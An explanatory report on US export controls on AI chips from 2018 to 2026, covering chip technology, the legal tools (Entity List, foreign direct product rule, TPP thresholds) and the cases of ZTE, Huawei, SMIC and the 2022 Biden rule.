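# US policy on advanced AI chips under Trump and Biden, 2018 to 2026, and what it teaches

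## AI chips and the law that controls their export

Since 2018 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors and the machines that make them. The policy has continued through Donald Trump's first term (2017 to 2021), Joe Biden's term (2021 to 2025) and Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. All three administrations used export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. They also tried different mixes of subsidies for American factories, tariffs and, in Trump's second term, government stakes in chip companies.

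According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), US policy has aimed fairly consistently to keep the American lead in advanced chips and the computing that depends on them, and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. Officials pointed to Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks military uses for commercial advances in chips and AI, and to a 2014 plan for a world-leading Chinese chip industry by 2030. People still dispute whether the controls work. Critics argue that they push Chinese firms to build their own chips, and that continued sales would keep those firms reliant on American suppliers. Defenders answer that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, and that each advanced chip sold helps make up for a shortfall in Chinese production.

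Both sides are arguing about compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models. Most compute comes from one kind of chip.

### What an AI chip does

A chip consists of billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Most chips are smaller than a postage stamp, but AI chips are larger. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia sells it for data centres, where thousands of them may work together.

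An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To process text, a computer converts it into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the results, over and over. An AI chip can do many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few, but the AI chip is less good at most other tasks. Most AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), because drawing a video game requires the same kind of parallel arithmetic.

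Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token (usually part of a word) in a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. One H100 running at its full rated speed, about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, would take about 27 years.

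Developers therefore split the work among thousands of chips, which must continually exchange results. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors stand idle. Within a server, Nvidia connects its chips with its own NVLink, which carries 900 gigabytes a second to and from each H100. Between servers, it uses InfiniBand, a type of fast network. Nvidia projected that training a model of 395 billion parameters would take 20 hours on H100s with an extended NVLink network, compared with seven days on a cluster of A100s, the previous generation. Training would be more than eight times as fast, although the chip's raw speed on 16-bit numbers had risen only about threefold. Arithmetic on shorter, 8-bit numbers accounts for some of the difference, and faster communication for much of the rest. These are projections by the company that sells the chips, for a workload it chose.

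Running a finished model is called inference. When a chip does this for a single user, it spends nearly all its time reading from memory rather than doing arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read essentially all the parameters from memory. The same 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

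Operators get around this by serving many users in one batch, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But each conversation needs its own working memory, so the amount of memory limits the size of the batch. This is why AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

Nvidia's H200 is a good test of how much memory matters, because it has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and differs only in its memory. Capacity rose from 80 gigabytes to 141, and bandwidth from 3.35 terabytes a second to 4.8. In Nvidia's published comparison, the H200 ran Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, with a batch of 32 requests against the H100's 8. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, likewise says in its specification page *NVIDIA H200 SXM* that the main benefit is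 in long conversations, where the H100 runs out of memory first.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H100 but owns no factory to make it. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, whose two largest suppliers, Cadence and Synopsys, are American. Nvidia sends the finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chip on a process it calls 4N. TSMC makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, including those that AMD and Google design. Only Samsung and Intel compete with it in making the most advanced chips, and neither has taken much of its AI chip business.

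Inside the plant, TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For the finest layers it uses EUV lithography, which prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. One company in the world sells the machines, ASML of the Netherlands. The Dutch government does not let ASML ship them to China, and CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, from a Washington think tank, judges that this should in principle close off chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes, the most advanced generations. ("Should in principle" is a sensible hedge: older lithography machines can print finer patterns if a factory runs several passes, at greater cost and with more defective chips.)

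Lithography is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip. Other machines deposit thin films, etch them away and inspect the result. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA hold strong positions in this equipment, as does Tokyo Electron of Japan. Before the controls tightened, American exports of such equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

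Almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which advanced AI chips use, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ChangXin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to produce it. The US government treats HBM as a separate bottleneck, and in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on HBM itself.

TSMC then packages the processor with its memory stacks, mounting them side by side on a thin base of silicon, close enough for thousands of tiny wires to run between them. This kind of packaging is difficult and TSMC does most of it, whereas ordinary chip packaging is a low-margin business with many suppliers. Packaging capacity has more than once limited the number of AI chips that Nvidia could ship. Server manufacturers install the packaged chips, typically eight to a machine, and deliver the servers to data centres.

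Very little of this happens in the United States, but nearly every stage uses American software or machinery. That lets the US government control chips that never enter the country.

### Licences, lists and country groups

The legal basis for controlling chip exports is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed and Trump signed in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. It gave the president standing authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the Act, the president "shall control" exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The authority covers foreigners as well as Americans, provided that the item falls under US jurisdiction.

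Congress's statement of policy in the U.S. Code allows export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary. Permitted purposes include furthering foreign policy and restricting items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. Supporters of chip controls can therefore cite the words about military potential, while opponents can cite those about the economy.

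The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. It chairs a process in which the departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The regulations include the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a code. AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

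An exporter has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If the shipment falls under a control, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS decides under a review policy announced in advance. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve, though it clarified in 2023 that it may still consider and approve individual cases. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. Applications for some destinations receive a presumption of approval. Changing the review policy can open or close a market even if the list of controlled goods stays the same. The Act bars BIS from charging a fee to consider or issue a licence.

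Some exports need no individual licence. Licence exceptions let a company ship if it meets set conditions. Under the validated end-user programme, BIS approves a foreign recipient once, and exporters can then send it designated goods.

The regulations sort destination countries into groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, which Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025), a law firm's note, describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China but not Macau. BIS extended its chip controls to Macau in January 2023 and now routinely names it alongside D:5. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other favoured partners.

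The controls on AI chips depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going, because a Chinese company could otherwise easily evade them by taking delivery in another country. An exporter needs a licence to supply any company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates that requirement. It refers to AI throughout as "Super Intelligence" or "SI", the term US agencies now use under Executive Order 14434.

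The Entity List names foreign organisations whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Naming organisations lets BIS target them precisely, but a listed group can still receive exports through a part that BIS has not named. The Congressional Research Service observed in September 2025 that a listing covered only specified parts of a firm and named subsidiaries, and that the memory maker ChangXin was not on the list at all. Crowell & Moring report that an amendment to the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in August 2025, requires BIS to tell Congress every year about licence applications involving listed entities in D:5 countries, so that legislators can see how often BIS refuses a licence.

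### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The most far-reaching legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. It has several versions for different products and buyers, including one for AI chips.

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders ten thousand of them from TSMC. The seller is Taiwanese and the buyer Chinese, and the goods would go straight from one to the other. But TSMC's production line includes etching and deposition machines that are themselves products of American technology. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table, lays out the tests that follow:

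1. Did American technology or software directly produce the item, or did it come from a plant with a major component that is itself a product of American technology? TSMC's machines satisfy this.
2. Is the item of the controlled type? If the chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090, yes.
3. Is the destination, or the buyer, within the scope of the rule? A company with its headquarters in Shanghai is.

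The chip now falls under US regulations, but TSMC does not necessarily need a licence to ship it. According to *Export Control Rules on Foreign-Made Goods to Be Amended*, a note by another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the company must still check the item, destination and user against the licensing rules. China is in Country Group D:5, so TSMC must apply to Washington for a licence before it ships the Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer. If a German company had ordered the same chip for its own use in Frankfurt, TSMC could have shipped it without applying.

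AEB points out in *Foreign-Direct Product Rules as part of US measures against Russia* that the rule applies most clearly to goods a foreign factory makes under an American licence, and that matters become "thornier" when the only American element is the plant. That situation is normal in chipmaking. Hardly any advanced factory runs without American machines, so the rule covers almost the whole industry. TSMC also has practical reasons to comply, since it depends on American toolmakers for spare parts and servicing and on American companies for most of its sales. Nvidia's chips are made on TSMC's lines in Taiwan and use American technology in their design, so US rules apply to them whatever route they take.

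### Measuring a chip's power

To control chips by their power, regulators need a number that a customs lawyer can work out from a brochure. Since October 2023 BIS has used total processing performance (TPP), together with a companion measure, performance density. The definitions come from the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued that month:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

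**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers by convention count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. "2 × MacTOPS" is therefore the speed printed on a data sheet, in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS (the same for numbers with a decimal point). The calculation multiplies that speed by the number of bits.

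Multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic in different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently in different formats, its highest score counts. For a chip with several processing units, the maker adds up the TPP of each.

Die area is the size of the piece of silicon, and the rule counts only logic made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories use. The rule includes density because a limit on TPP alone would let buyers assemble the same power from a larger number of small, advanced chips.

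Data sheets can mislead anyone calculating TPP, because Nvidia advertises two speeds for its recent chips and BIS counts only the lower, "dense" one. The "sparse" speed is twice as high because the chips can skip part of the arithmetic if a developer sets some of a model's parameters to zero. For the A100, Nvidia (2021) lists 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits, or 624 with sparsity. The correct TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in 2023. The dense 8-bit speed, 624 TOPS, gives the same TPP, since 624 × 8 is also 4,992.

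The H100's data sheet lists only one 16-bit speed, 1,979 TFLOPS, with a footnote that the speed is half as high without sparsity. Half of 1,979 is about 989, and multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Missing the footnote would lead to a TPP above 31,000. The H200's sheet (Nvidia, 2023) lists the same speeds with the same footnote, so its TPP is also roughly 15,800. These figures are for the SXM versions, which plug into Nvidia's own server boards. The H100 on an ordinary expansion card is slower, with a TPP of about 12,100.

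The H20 is a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits. Multiplying either speed by its bit length gives a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists a performance density of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100. Both figures match the chip's TPP divided by the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres. The A100's die is slightly larger, at 826 square millimetres, and its density is about 6.0.

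| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80GB | 2.0TB/s | 600GB/s |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 80GB | 3.35TB/s | 900GB/s |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 141GB | 4.8TB/s | 900GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 96GB | 4.0TB/s | 900GB/s |

Neither measure accounts for the right-hand side of the table. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 can serve a large language model nearly twice as fast. The H20's arithmetic is far slower than the H100's, but its memory is larger and faster. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives its link speed as 900 gigabytes a second, which is no lower than the H100's. The H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in training a large model, but SemiAnalysis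 put it more than 20% ahead in inference, even though the H100 has over six times the TPP.

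## 2018 to January 2021: ZTE, Huawei and the first Trump administration

The first Trump administration used access to chips to pressure Chinese companies over concerns other than AI. Officials cited sanctions evasion, stolen trade secrets, spying through 5G mobile networks and links with the Chinese military. They came closest to the later argument about compute in June 2019, when the Commerce Department blacklisted five Chinese organisations it accused of developing supercomputers for military use. Even so, most of the legal methods that later administrations applied to AI chips date from these years.

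### ZTE: a ban and a bargain

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had broken the US embargo on Iran by supplying it with networks containing American equipment. It had also shipped equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, then a record. It paid $892 million. BIS suspended the other $300 million, along with a seven-year ban on receiving American exports, on condition that ZTE committed no more violations and told the truth.

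ZTE had assured the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, it learned that ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and that all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. BIS activated the ban on 15 April, reasoning in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* that another $300 million penalty was unlikely to make ZTE truthful when $892 million had not.

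The ban covered even off-the-shelf parts and commercial software. American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra's *BIS Activates Export Denial Against*. ZTE's smartphones ran on Qualcomm chips, and it could not sell them without processors. ZTE had warned BIS that a ban "would effectively destroy the Company", and in early May it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

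Trump then announced that he had told the Commerce Department to help get ZTE "back into business", complained that China was losing too many jobs, and linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating with Beijing. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid a fine of $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, and replaced its board and senior leadership. It also had to keep a compliance team, chosen by BIS, inside the company for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July but could reimpose it if ZTE broke the rules again.

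The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018) calls these the harshest penalties ever imposed in such a case. The monitors were a real addition, but BIS had concluded as recently as April that more fines would not reform ZTE, and no new finding about the company explains the change. In June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final version.

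### Fujian Jinhua: listed for what it might do

On 30 October 2018, BIS put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. The state-backed company was close to finishing a large plant for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Micron, the American memory maker, had sued over the alleged theft of its designs, but the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) gave a broader reason for the listing, saying that Jinhua's output would threaten the "long term economic viability" of American companies that supply memory for military systems. *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (Lawder, 2018) reported that the administration feared a flood of cheap chips.

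ZTE had admitted its crimes, but BIS listed Jinhua for what it might do in future. *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2018) cited a "significant risk of becoming involved" in harmful activities. BIS also treated the commercial survival of American firms as a military matter.

The listing required a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial. Jinhua had a nearly complete factory but still needed American machines and the engineers who installed and serviced them. The engineers left, Jinhua's Taiwanese partner UMC suspended the joint project, and production stalled within months. UMC pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge in 2020. Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it of economic espionage in February 2024, more than five years after the listing.

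### Why the 2019 Huawei listing leaked

Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, was a much bigger target. On 16 May 2019, BIS added it to the Entity List with 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, its chip-design subsidiary. The legal case, set out in BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), rested mainly on an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran. In public, officials talked more about 5G. They feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries or disrupt their networks, which Huawei denied. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo later spoke of protecting "the integrity of next-generation networks worldwide", quoted in Lightwave's *U.S. Commerce Department closes Huawei chip ban escape hatches*.

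The listing required a licence for all items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, again with a presumption of denial. This sounds like a complete ban, but much of what Huawei bought was not subject to the regulations at all. In 2019 a chip could come under them in three ways:

1. A factory in the United States made it.
2. A factory abroad made it, and controlled American components accounted for more than 25% of its value.
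3. It was a direct product of American technology under the older foreign direct product rule. Both the technology and the finished chip had to be controlled for national security reasons, which, as *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions, Aims to Close Loopholes* explains, left out smartphones and mass-market chipsets.

TSMC could keep shipping Huawei, without a licence, a phone processor that HiSilicon had designed with American software and TSMC had made on American machines. The chip came from Taiwan, so the first test did not apply. The software and machines were not components of the chip, so they did not count towards the 25%. The old direct product rule did not cover it either, because it was a mass-market chip. TSMC also made HiSilicon's first Ascend AI chips.

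Within weeks of the listing, Intel and Micron had resumed selling Huawei millions of dollars' worth of products, because goods that American companies make abroad do not always count as American, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. tech companies sidestep Trump ban to keep selling to Huawei*. The sales were legal, but Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, pointed out in The Star's *US companies find legal ways around Trump's Huawei blacklist* (2019) that the department could easily redefine which foreign-made goods the rules covered without asking Congress.

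BIS also issued a temporary general licence that let phone networks, including rural American ones, maintain their existing Huawei equipment while they looked for replacements. It kept extending the licence until August 2020.

Huawei used the time to stockpile. Its annual accounts show inventories of 167 billion yuan at the end of 2019, 73% more than a year earlier. Its revenue grew by 19% that year, despite the listing.

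### How the 2020 rules closed the gaps

A year after the listing, the Commerce Department accused Huawei of undermining it by having chips designed and made abroad with American technology. The rule that BIS issued on 15 May 2020 created a new version of the foreign direct product rule for specially marked companies on the Entity List, meaning Huawei and its affiliates. It dropped the requirement that the finished chip be controlled for national security reasons. A foreign-made chip now needed a licence if it met three conditions:

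- The plant used essential equipment that was itself a direct product of specified American technology. Even testing equipment could count.
- The chip came from a design that Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced.
- The seller knew that the chip was destined for one of them.

HiSilicon's processor met all three. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May, the day it also announced plans for a plant in Arizona. Manufacturers could still ship chips until 14 September if production had begun before 15 May, and Huawei hurried to collect as many as it could.

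The second condition left a gap. Huawei could no longer have its own designs made, but it could buy standard chips from another designer, such as MediaTek of Taiwan, even if TSMC made them on the same production lines. Manufacturers also complained that they could not always tell whose design a chip was, because several companies often contribute to a single design.

BIS removed the condition on 17 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) required a licence for a chip from a plant with American equipment, "no matter from whose design". The rule applied if Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or user of the chip, or if the chip would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered. BIS refused an industry association's request to exempt older kinds of chip. It also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, many in cloud computing,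 and ended the temporary general licence except for cybersecurity work.

| What Huawei wanted to buy | From May 2019 | From May 2020 | From August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip made in the United States | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Its own design, made by TSMC | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Another company's standard chip, made abroad on American machines | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | Licence needed |

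The August rule was hard to evade because it depended on the tools a factory used, and hardly any advanced factory could do without American machines. A supplier gained nothing by moving production to another country, reducing the American content or changing the designer.

Huawei could still receive chips under licence. BIS promised to review applications case by case if the chips could support only 4G and older networks, and in November 2020 Qualcomm obtained a licence to sell Huawei 4G phone chips. This was consistent with the administration's stated concern about 5G.

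Huawei's stockpile delayed the damage. Its revenue still grew by about 4% in 2020, to 891 billion yuan, but fell by 29% in 2021, to 637 billion. Revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by half, while sales to network operators fell by only about 7%. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Huawei sold the brand largely because the rules kept it from getting the components it needed under Huawei's ownership.

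The May rule also changed policy in Britain. In January 2020 the British government had decided to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. It reversed the decision in July, after its cybersecurity agency concluded that Huawei would have to replace its usual chips with ones that would be harder to vet.

### Persuading the Dutch to withhold EUV

US officials had already run into the 25% test in the Netherlands. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which news reports identified as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The US Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether it could block the sale, but the American content was too low, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

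So the administration tried to persuade the Dutch. Its officials held at least four rounds of talks with them about the security risks, and Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and the machine stayed in the Netherlands. The timing suggests that American pressure decided the matter, but this is not certain, because Reuters relied on unnamed sources and the Dutch declined to discuss the case.

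This may have been the most consequential measure of the period for AI chips, and it involved no new American rule. But the Dutch decision did not cover older lithography equipment, and ASML expected its sales to China to rise in 2020. The gap was still a grievance in Washington in April 2026, when John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, urged the second Trump administration to curb ASML's sales of the older machines. He wrote that Trump's first administration had "rightly identified lithography exports", as Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported.

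### SMIC: a red line with a loose definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December 2020, a month before Trump left office. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in the military industry. BIS did not publish the evidence, and SMIC denied any military ties.

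The terms for SMIC were milder than Huawei's. BIS set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and said it would review other items case by case. SMIC mostly made older chips, and a Commerce official told reporters that the company would certainly need an American tool to go below 10 nanometres. The official called the measure a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

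The word "uniquely" weakened the rule, because many of the machines that etch or deposit layers for a 7-nanometre chip can do the same for a 14-nanometre one and so are not uniquely required for either. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, a law firm's note, observed that the rule did not specify which items it covered. BIS also did not apply the new direct product rule to SMIC, so the company could still buy many Japanese and Dutch machines without an American licence.

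BIS also did not refuse most applications. The Commerce Department approved licences worth about $61 billion for sales to Huawei and $42 billion for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, according to figures that a House committee later released. Those totals overstate actual trade, because companies often do not use the full value of a licence, but they show how much the effect of a listing depended on the officials who handled the applications. By 2022 SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made without EUV.

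### Lessons in Washington and Beijing

Officials who favoured controls saw ZTE and Jinhua as proof that cutting off a few essential supplies could cripple a company within weeks or months. Such a cutoff works quickly on a company with no reserves and no other supplier, but Huawei had large stocks and a year's warning, and its revenue did not fall until more than a year and a half after its listing.

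Critics in both parties, however, argued that if a president trades away one security measure, the targets of the next will wait for a deal. Trump gave them a second example in June 2019, six weeks after the Huawei listing, when he met Xi Jinping in Osaka and announced that American companies could sell to Huawei again. The administration still tightened the rules twice in 2020, so bargaining did not permanently weaken its policy. But it did add to the uncertainty in the year when Huawei was building up its stocks.

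The episode strengthened the case in Beijing for replacing American technology, an aim the government had already set out in its 2014 plan. In October 2020, two months after the second Huawei rule, the Communist Party's Central Committee called self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support" for national development. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the government's aims. Until 2018, a Chinese phone or server maker had little commercial reason to choose a domestic chip that was slower or less reliable than an American one. After the US actions against ZTE and Huawei, it had to consider that Washington might cut off its supply of American chips.

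## 2021 to October 2022: the Biden administration's case for restricting compute

For most of its first two years, the Biden administration kept Trump's restrictions on Huawei and SMIC and added some names to the Entity List. On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a much broader rule that barred every buyer in China, civilian or military, from getting the best AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Officials had previously cut off companies over what they had done or might do, but now argued that China's access to compute was itself a danger to American security.

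### From two generations ahead to the largest possible lead

For decades the United States allowed sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China as long as American technology stayed about two generations ahead. Many of these technologies needed a licence, but the government approved most applications, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay written after he left office, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, traced the policy to a wider assumption among officials that China was running the same race a few steps behind and that the American lead would last.

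In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up in 2018 under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended making the two-generation lead official policy. Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions* reported that this would formalise what regulators had long been doing. To keep the lead, NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse most licences for advanced lithography machines. The proposal covered both EUV machines and the older "immersion" machines, which can print chips at 16 nanometres and below.

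NSCAI asked for much less on AI chips themselves. It proposed that sellers certify that their most powerful chips would not be used for mass surveillance or other human rights abuses, and send BIS a quarterly list of all their sales of such chips to China. BIS would raise the performance threshold as chips improved. NSCAI warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would substantially damage American chip companies and could make the country less competitive overall. In its draft executive order, it wrote that controls were meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

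Some of the commission's members already doubted that a two-generation lead was safe. Its vice-chair, Bob Work, said that the United States was "110 miles away" from falling two generations behind, according to WestExec, referring to the distance from China to Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. In July 2021, Sullivan complained in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021) that Americans had taken their advantages in hardware for granted. The United States had held more than 35% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990.

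Sullivan announced the new aim on 16 September 2022, a month after Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the old "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead no longer suited the times. He said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

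Suppose, for example, that the best chips double in speed every two years and the United States lets China buy any chip that is at least four years old. China's chips will always be a quarter as fast as the best ones. If Washington instead freezes the limit at today's level, China's chips will be a sixteenth as fast as the best ones in four years and a sixty-fourth as fast in eight, unless China learns to make better ones itself.

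Sullivan's reason was that computing, along with biotechnology and clean energy, was a "force multiplier" for other technologies, so a lead in chips would bring a lead in much else. He also said that the controls the United States and its allies imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and showed that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as keep technology from it. Russia was a poor guide to China, however. Washington had many partners in controlling exports to Russia, which was a small customer with a weak chip industry. China had bought 29% of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018, according to the commission.

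### The security argument

Neither Sullivan nor BIS set out the case for restricting compute as a formal argument, but together with the commission they supplied four premises:

1. Advanced AI has military, intelligence, cyber and weapons uses.
2. Advanced AI needs large amounts of compute.
3. Compute is physical and countable, and only a few firms can make the best chips.
4. The United States cannot tell civilian buyers in China from military ones.

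If all four are true, the United States can limit the Chinese military's AI only by limiting compute for the whole of China.

**Military uses.** The October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), attributed to China uses of compute that included faster military planning and logistics, autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance of citizens. The commission had also warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks. As evidence, BIS cited the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which China's National University of Defense Technology had built with American processors and which BIS believed were used for nuclear weapons work. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* adds that the Chinese military and government had for years openly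 requested American chips for AI in their purchasing records.

The Tianhe machines show that China's military wanted American chips, but they are better evidence about weapons simulation than about AI. BIS had restricted exports to their operators in 2015, years before large language models. Beijing objected that security was a pretext. The day after the rule came out, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said Washington was abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. Sullivan's speech made this charge harder to dismiss, because a lead "as large as possible" in a foundational technology would be commercial as well as military.

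**The need for compute.** OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. One A100 running at full speed would need 32 years to do this. A thousand would need about 12 days, or roughly a month at the speeds developers achieve in practice. A country without thousands of good chips would therefore struggle to train such models. The commission also focused on hardware because algorithms were already widely available, so controls on them would probably fail.

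But the compute needed for a given result falls over time. OpenAI calculated in 2020 that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition program had halved about every 16 months. And many military uses, such as recognising a vehicle from a drone, can rely on small models and modest chips. A limit on compute would do more to hold back the largest models than to deny China military AI altogether.

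CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* observed in January 2021 that the United States and a few allies dominated the production of advanced chips. Fubon, a Taiwanese financial firm, estimated that Nvidia alone had 95% of AI chip sales in China. Sellers can count chips and record who bought them, as the commission's proposed quarterly reports would have required, but no one can track a published algorithm this way.

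Critics accepted that there were few suppliers but pointed out that some were not American. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, asked whether the administration should have spent more time winning over allies before acting. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who supported the controls, called them "fundamentally unilateral" in Time's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* and argued that the Cold War had shown how much such controls depend on other countries.

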